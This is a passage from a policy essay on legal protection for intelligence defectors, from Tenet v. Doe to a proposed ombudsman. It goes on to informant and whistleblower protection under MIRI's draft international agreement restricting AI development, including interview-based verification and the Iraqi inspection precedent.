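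The Does made a more modest request than wages, asking the courts to restore their payments temporarily and to order the CIA to give them a fair internal hearing. A federal judge in Washington state let most of the case continue. The government had claimed in its first motion not to know what PL-110 was, then admitted in its second that the programme and its regulations existed. The judge said this reversal weakened the government's credibility. When the Does' lawyers asked for the regulations, the CIA handed over a censored selection, and defectors' safety and security was described in them as a "continuing obligation of the CIA", according to Hale and Alaniz. A CIA official swore that no rule required the agency to support anyone for life.

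The appeals court in San Francisco agreed with the judge, two to one. It read *Totten* as a rule about contracts that did not cover a demand for fair treatment. The government could keep secrets out of court through the state secrets privilege, in which the head of a department personally asks a judge to exclude certain evidence and the judge decides whether the case can go on without it. Judge Marsha Berzon accepted that the Does might lose even if all they said was true. But the Los Angeles Times' *Pair Who Claim to Be Spies Can Sue CIA, Court Rules* reported her warning that dismissing their case at the start would give a "corrosive appearance of inequitable treatment" to people who had taken great risks.

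The Supreme Court reversed this unanimously on 2 March 2005. Rehnquist wrote that *Totten* bars any suit whose success depends on a secret espionage relationship, however the plaintiffs frame it. The Court found the state secrets privilege inadequate because a judge might reject it and let the relationship become public. It distinguished an earlier case that allowed a dismissed CIA employee to sue, because the agency admitted that he had worked there. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, added that Congress could change the rule.

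### Whether the rule is a good one

In *Tenet v. Doe*, Clement, Keisler and colleagues (2004) argued for the government that the CIA could not answer such a complaint without confirming or denying that someone had spied for it. Sources who saw this happen might stop talking. The rule also protects agencies from what lawyers call greymail, in which people bring baseless suits because the government would rather pay than discuss secrets in court. SCOTUSblog's *More on Tenet v. Doe* notes that the justices gave this worry some weight. A hostile intelligence service might even have someone sue to see how the CIA responded.

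These arguments are stronger against an open trial about what a spy did than against the Does' request for a fair hearing behind closed doors. The Does' lawyers had clearances, the CIA had approved every document they filed, and nobody had identified the Does.

The rule may also damage recruitment, which it is meant to protect. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld thought the Does' suit should fail, but hoped their story was fictional, because doubt about such promises would make it harder to recruit spies. A sensible source who knows she can't enforce a lifetime pension will ask for more cash at the start. The agency then pays more to people it has not yet checked, and has less left for those who fall ill later in life.

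Secrecy also binds the two sides unequally. The U.S. Supreme Court's transcript shows that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor asked early in the hearing whether the government could itself enforce such an agreement. She had good reason to ask, because in 1980 the court had let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without permission. His case differed from a secret agent's because he was an acknowledged employee. Still, if a defector signs an ordinary secrecy agreement, courts may enforce her promise of silence but not the agency's promise of support.

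Keeping espionage agreements out of open court seems right, but the *Totten* rule also leaves the agency as the final judge of its own promises, which seems wrong. If the government had announced an AI specialist's defection, she could argue that *Totten* doesn't apply because the relationship is no longer secret, but she could not count on winning.

### Inspectors general, committees and closed hearings

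After the 1987 hearings, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered giving the CIA an independent inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from inside it. Webster asked for time to improve the existing office, and the *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989) records that the committee settled for new reporting duties. Congress created an independent inspector general the next year. The office is a sensible first place for a defector to go because it can take complaints from anyone and see secret files, but it can only recommend that the agency pay her.

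Congressional committees can question a CIA director in private, and directors dislike having to explain an unhappy defector. Committees don't decide individual claims, though, and a foreigner in hiding has no voters to press her case. Congress has occasionally paid people whom the courts turned away. In the 1960s the United States sent South Vietnamese commandos into the North, where many were captured. American officials declared them dead and stopped their pay. When survivors sued in the 1990s, government lawyers invoked *Totten*. In 1996, after publicity that a defector in hiding could hardly seek, Congress voted $20 million for the commandos, about $40,000 each.

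Britain offers more through its Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a panel of judges and senior lawyers that hears complaints about the conduct of the intelligence services. The tribunal can examine secret documents, sit in private and award compensation. When it rejects a complaint, it usually tells the complainant only that it has made no finding in her favour, so she may never learn whether the agency disproved her story or the tribunal thought the conduct lawful.

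People can also bring claims over broken promises in the ordinary British courts. Martin McGartland had infiltrated the IRA for the police in Northern Ireland, and in 1999 a gunman shot him several times at his home in England. He and his partner, Joanne Asher, sued the home secretary, saying that MI5 had failed to give him the care and support it owed him after the shooting. In *McGartland v. Home Secretary* (2015), the Court of Appeal allowed the government to use a closed procedure, in which the judge sees secret evidence that the claimants can't see. A lawyer with a security clearance, called a special advocate, argues for the claimants but can barely communicate with them after seeing the evidence.

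This is a poor way to test whether someone is telling the truth, because the person who could point out a mistake in the file is absent. It is still better than the rule in *Totten*, which prevented the Does' claim from being heard, because McGartland's claim could reach a judge who had power over MI5.

### An ombudsman and a copy in someone else's safe

The United States could improve on the Helms Panel without trying espionage disputes in open court. Congress could create a small office led by an independent ombudsman who settles complaints and has clearance to see every resettlement file. The ombudsman should never have worked for the agency, and should hear the defector in person and give her written reasons for the decision, even if she has to read them in a secure room.

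The office would need the power to order payments. An ombudsman who could only advise would have the same weakness as the inspector general, and an agency short of money would be tempted to ignore the advice. Payments should continue while a complaint is pending, because someone who can't pay her rent will accept almost any settlement. Requiring a judge's approval for awards above a limit, say $2 million, would address fears that a secret official might spend without control.

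The ombudsman's office would have two drawbacks. Its files would list defectors in one place, and a hostile service would badly want them, so the office should keep them on paper and have a very small staff. The office would also deal with the same few CIA officials for years and might come to see complainants as they do. Augustyn, for example, remembered the Does as the noisiest of many "serial complainers". A fixed five-year term and an annual report to Congress on the number of complaints, with no names, would help with this.

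A written agreement matters whoever decides the dispute. The Does relied on what officers had told them years before, and the agency disputed in general terms that any such duty existed. If the ombudsman or a judge holds a signed copy, neither side can dispute what it says, and the defector doesn't have to keep a dangerous document at home. A deposited agreement wouldn't overcome *Totten* by itself, but it would make the promise much harder to deny to an inspector general or a senator.

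Money that the state has already set aside is safer still. Suppose that it wants to guarantee the engineer $60,000 a year for 30 years, rising with inflation. If a fund earns 3 percent a year more than inflation, it has to start with

60,000 × (1 − 1.03^−30) / 0.03 ≈ $1.2 million.

That is less than the $2 million the CIA reportedly paid the former KGB colonel Alexander Zaporozhsky. An ordinary trust deed does not have to mention intelligence work, so she could probably sue like anyone else if a trustee stole the money.

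### Terms for the hypothetical engineer

She should settle these terms before the debriefing starts, with a lawyer whom the state pays for but doesn't choose.

1. The state will not send her or her family back, whatever she tells it and however useful that proves.
2. She may take a new identity or keep her own name, and may change her mind later. Officials will tell her each year how they assess the danger, and at once if it rises.
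3. A trust will pay her $60,000 a year, less whatever she earns above an agreed level. Full payment resumes within 30 days if she loses her job.
4. Any restriction on her work will name particular tasks and end after 12 months. The state will make up the lost salary and vouch for her qualifications.
5. She may choose her own doctor and therapist, and the agency may not see their notes.
6. The state will list what it will try to do for her parents and brother, and will say plainly that it can't guarantee their safety.
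7. She may publish what she likes, apart from a short list of named secrets. An official has 30 days to object to a text, and silence counts as permission.
8. She loses her reward only if the ombudsman finds that she knowingly lied. Honest mistakes don't count.
9. Her husband has his own agreement and his own share of the money, so that neither of them has to stay in the marriage to stay safe.
10. The ombudsman keeps the signed copy and decides disputes, and the agency will obey.

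No such ombudsman exists in the United States, so the last term would have to name someone else, perhaps a retired judge with a clearance. The agency could ignore that person's decisions without facing a court. Officials may also resist the fourth term if they distrust her, and the third if they expect to need many such trusts. She would do better to accept a smaller income than to give up the trust, because John Doe's stipend was generous enough while it lasted, but he could not get it back when he needed it again.

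A frightened person with a child and no passport is in no position to bargain over ten clauses. The state should therefore write them as standard terms before any defector arrives, and offer every engineer the same terms except for the reward, however much information they provide.

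## Protecting informants under an international AI agreement

If a defector's home state and the receiving state had signed an agreement to limit AI and had promised to let insiders report breaches, a defector who reported a breach would be helping to enforce a rule that her own state had accepted.

An international agreement that limits AI and protects citizens who report breaches weakens one of the main arguments against disloyalty. Youngjae Lee objected that a disloyal citizen takes over decisions that belong to the state. But a state that signs such an agreement has already decided to keep to the limit and to let its citizens report a breach. If it changes its mind, it can withdraw openly.

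The permission covers only information about the breach, so an engineer who reports a hidden data centre still has no right to hand over her laboratory's training methods. It is also weaker if the state signed under pressure. An engineer whose government joined to escape sanctions could reasonably say that it never freely accepted the rule.

### What MIRI's draft would promise

No such agreement exists, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has drafted one. MIRI thinks that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility.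 The United States and China would lead through an Executive Council, with a technical body under it. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this is missing.

Article VIII would restrict research as well as chips, and Article IX sets out ways to check that states comply. Each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers who work in areas close to the banned fields. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors could use a list of these researchers to find people to talk to, but a government could also use it to stop them at the border.

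Article X protects anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about a breach of the agreement, including employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials. It also protects relatives and close associates who help the informant or face risk because of the disclosure. States may not dismiss, blacklist, threaten, prosecute or imprison any of these people, or restrict their movement. Secrecy clauses in contracts have no force against a protected report, and mistreating an informant is a breach of the agreement.

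States would also offer informants and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them travel documents and arrange safe transit. Scher and colleagues think the 1951 Refugee Convention could provide the framework but may need an amendment to make AI whistleblowing a ground for asylum. An engineer who reports a chip count may not have expressed a political opinion, so ordinary asylum law might not cover her. Even without an amendment, the agreement would help her claim, because a government that has promised not to prosecute such reports can hardly describe her punishment as normal law enforcement.

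Credible information can lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The host state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call. Meanwhile, officials from another member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Nobody could secretly remove 50,000 chips in that time, though staff could delete many files. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

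The draft's voting rule is a weakness that matters to informants. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, the council acts only by unanimous consent, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site and the 24-hour period would never begin. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because its executive council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority.

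The other weakness is that two clauses conflict. The technical body must protect informants' identities, but it must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. Read literally, the second clause would send a Chinese engineer's report to Beijing. The drafters should exempt names and any other details that would reveal who supplied the information.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

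*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) compares six ways of checking compliance, three of which depend on people. Whistleblower programmes are simple and could start soon, but they work only if enough people know about a violation and at least one is willing to report it. Interviews can also get information from people who did not mean to reveal it, unless they lie well. National intelligence agencies can work without the other state's cooperation, though their methods are more hostile and other countries can't easily check what they find.

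Ordinary encrypted messages may not protect an informant whose government has put a camera above her desk. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that companies regularly send staff to a nearby building that the other side has secured. If everyone stays for the same length of time, a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informant. Inside, an employee could read her company's declarations on a screen that neither side's officials can see. An engineer who had wired six data halls, for example, would notice if her company had declared only four.

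The two sides would agree on narrow questions before the interviews. Without such limits, a company would fear losing its trade secrets, and its government might refuse to let staff attend. Agreed questions would also let the company ask its employees afterwards whether the interviewers had pressed them for more. This safeguard is risky because an employer who may ask what the interviewers said can also ask what the employee answered.

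Better lie detection would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. Scher (2026) disagrees in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, listing lie detection research among 28 possible mechanisms and arguing that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. At the 16 percent false-alarm rate in the National Research Council's polygraph example, testing 5,000 innocent researchers would cast suspicion on about 800.

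There is little disagreement about whistleblowers themselves. Aaron Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already judged whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to work in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But Scher co-wrote both that report and MIRI's draft, so these opinions are not independent. Nobody has tried such a programme between rival states.

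### How many people would have to keep the secret

The chance that an informant will come forward depends on how many people know about a project. AI companies often list the people who worked on a model, which gives a rough idea of that number.

| Model | Listed contributors | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 287, of whom 85 core | Baker and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 470 | Scher and colleagues |
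| Gemini | 1,254, of whom 712 core | Baker and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 | Scher and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | 529 (222 core) or 559 | Both, with different totals |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 | Scher and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 177 | Scher and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | 168 | Scher and colleagues |

Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to six models. Allowing for companies that publish no contributor list, they estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies, and they think only a few hundred of these are critical. David Luan, who ran an AI laboratory at Amazon, put the number of people he would trust with a giant computing budget at "sub-150".

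Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 168 people on the shortest list had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them would report it is 1 − 0.99^168, or about 82 percent. With a team of 20, the chance falls to 18 percent. If the state chose those 20 for their loyalty, and this lowered each person's chance to 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one report would be 4 percent.

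Having many potential informants is less reassuring than it looks, because colleagues do not decide independently whether to report. They fear the same police and may share the same beliefs. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Vladimir Pasechnik did not defect until 18 years after the decree that began its modern form. Asylum and a safe way to report might have led someone to come forward sooner, but a cheating state would try to keep its staff away from both.

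Research is also easier to hide than a large training run. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models took fewer than eight H100 chips, or the equivalent, to develop. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. A few trusted researchers could therefore make progress unnoticed, though they would need many more chips to test their ideas at scale.

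Automation could shrink the group further. Scher wrote in June 2026 that people were still important in AI research, but he expected that to change substantially within several years. He warns that once AI systems can do the research, "only compute is needed". AI systems are also easy to copy.

A laboratory with few human researchers would still depend on people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that managers would have to order the violation, and that others would have to build, supply and maintain the data centre. The best informant might be an electrician or a network engineer. Baker and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who did so would know about it.

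### What nuclear and chemical inspectors may ask

Existing treaties give inspectors much weaker powers to question people than MIRI's draft would need. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets inspectors interview any staff at an inspected site, but only in the presence of the host state's representatives, who may object to questions as irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists, the state answers in writing. Inspectors can record any refusal in their report. When investigating an alleged chemical attack, they may also interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff.

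Nuclear inspectors' authority to interview people is disputed. MIRI's drafters cite inspections under the Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access, as a precedent for interviews. But the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2005 report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* lists access to individuals among measures that "extend beyond the formal requirements" of Iran's agreements. An Iranian official later made the same point when refusing interviews, according to the Financial Tribune. François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Tehran, thought interviews could count as legitimate information gathering if they kept to nuclear material.

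Democracies also guard their sites. In the United States, for example, 22 USC 8162 requires American officials to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times during Additional Protocol inspections.

| Rules | Whom inspectors may interview | Home state's officials in the room | Help for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any staff at the site | Yes, if the state wishes | None |
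| Nuclear safeguards | No explicit power | Usually | None |
| UN resolution on Iraq, 2002 | Anyone | Only if inspectors agree | Travel abroad with relatives |
| MIRI's draft | Researchers in or near banned fields | They may oversee the interview | Asylum and safe transit for those who report a breach |

Inspectors have found interviews valuable despite these limits. In a history by PNNL, an American national laboratory, two veterans of nuclear inspections agreed that access to individuals had been key in Iraq, though one added that inspectors had to find the right people. AI inspectors would also have difficulty finding them, since the published lists of contributors leave out most of the people who build data centres.

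### Iraqi scientists who would not leave

Inspectors in Iraq had the strongest powers to interview people that any inspectors have ever had. In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 let them question anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and help interviewees travel with their families.

By January 2003 Iraq had effectively ruled out interviews abroad, according to *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), a Military.com item that cites the Washington Post. Inside Iraq, those asked for interviews insisted on having a witness present. UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* reported that the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors had asked 13 people for private interviews but had not held any.

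Pressure from the Security Council brought some change. Iraq accepted private interviews in mid-February, a month before the invasion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. The nuclear inspectors eventually interviewed 17 people of their choice. At first these people wanted an Iraqi observer present, and later they asked for a recording, perhaps to prove to their government what they had said. Only two spoke in private with no recording. Most of the interviews still helped the inspectors understand what remained of Iraq's nuclear capabilities.

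A right to leave is also of little use if no country will accept the informant. Time's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that Cyprus agreed to host interviews but refused to give the scientists asylum, although Britain and the United States had offered to take them. An AI agreement should therefore name countries that will accept informants, preferably neutral ones. The same rules would let an American engineer report a hidden American site and claim asylum, which the US government would find easier to accept if she went to Switzerland instead of China.

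No clause can force a government to let people leave, but inspectors could treat a refusal as evidence, as they do when a state keeps them out of a building. They should ask for many people at once, because if they asked for only one engineer, her government would know whom to suspect.

### False reports, espionage and states outside the agreement

An informant might lie for money or to punish a manager. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only after independent evidence confirmed a report. Protection should not depend on confirmation, though, because an honest informant can be wrong, or her employer may have removed the evidence.

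Scher and colleagues worry that people may see rewards for informants as paying citizens "to defect on their own countries". The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, but a breach of an AI treaty might produce no fine to share. If a rival government chose the amount and paid it, the reward would look much like a bribe. A jointly funded reward, with the amount fixed in advance, would be easier to defend.

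A state could also send a false informant to provoke an inspection of a site it wanted to see. Asking for independent evidence first would make this harder but would take time. Even so, inspections should not need near certainty. In the earlier table, demanding an inspection required 75 percent confidence because a mistaken demand would do three times as much harm as a missed violation. Agreed rules would reduce that harm. If it fell to half the harm of a missed violation, the threshold would be 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 33 percent.

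Home states will suspect inspectors of recruiting spies, and they have had reason to. According to Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists*, the Bush administration asked UN inspectors to seek defections aggressively before the Iraq war, and some American officials wanted to remove scientists by force. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, replied that his team would not abduct anyone and was "not serving as a defection agency". He was right, because a government that believes every interview is a recruitment attempt has an excuse to refuse them all. The interviewers should work for the treaty body, keep to the agreed questions and accept no copied code or model weights. If an informant also wants to tell a foreign government about training methods, she should have to approach it separately, without the agreement's protection.

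States outside the agreement have made their citizens no promises under it. Article X still seems to offer asylum to informants from these states, since it also covers reports of other activities that seriously risk human extinction. But their governments regard them as ordinary defectors, and the case for helping them rests on the danger they reveal. A member state could also withdraw after 12 months' notice, so the agreement should protect past informants even after their government has left.

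Scher warns that, without safeguards, governments could use verification for political repression, though he considers whistleblower programmes among the least intrusive methods. Interviews and employment records are more worrying, because a government could use them to harass researchers who have broken no rules.

### The hypothetical engineer under such an agreement

Suppose that the engineer's home state and the receiving state had both joined an agreement like MIRI's before she went to the conference. Her undeclared data centre, with 50,000 chips, would be more than 3,000 times the size at which monitoring begins. At the speed assumed earlier, it would pass the limit for a training run in

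10^24 / (50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 50,000 seconds,

or about 14 hours. Even the 30,000 chips that she connected herself would take only 23 hours. She would not need to know what the planned model was for, since the undeclared chips are already a breach. Her strongest evidence would be enough, and the hearsay would matter much less. Her report alone, which gave a 40 percent chance that the site existed, would pass the 33 percent threshold for an inspection.

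An AI specialist who wants to report a site might not have to defect. She could report it during a routine visit to a secured building and go back to work. If she did leave, the receiving state would owe her family protection whether or not it valued what she knew. Her parents and siblings would also have a claim to asylum and safe transit. Any training code she had copied would probably fall outside the agreement's protection, so she would do better to leave it behind.

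Suppose an informant reports that her home state is hiding 50,000 chips. Under the agreement, the state would have promised not to punish her or her relatives, but a government that is already breaking the agreement may break that promise too. The treaty body should try to get her parents and brother out of the country before it asks for an inspection, though every week of delay gives the laboratory with the chips more time to train AI models.

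An inspection team that drives straight to a site named by an informant would reveal to the government that someone had disclosed it. Inspecting five sites on the same day would make the source harder to guess, but it would use a quarter of the year's inspection allowance.
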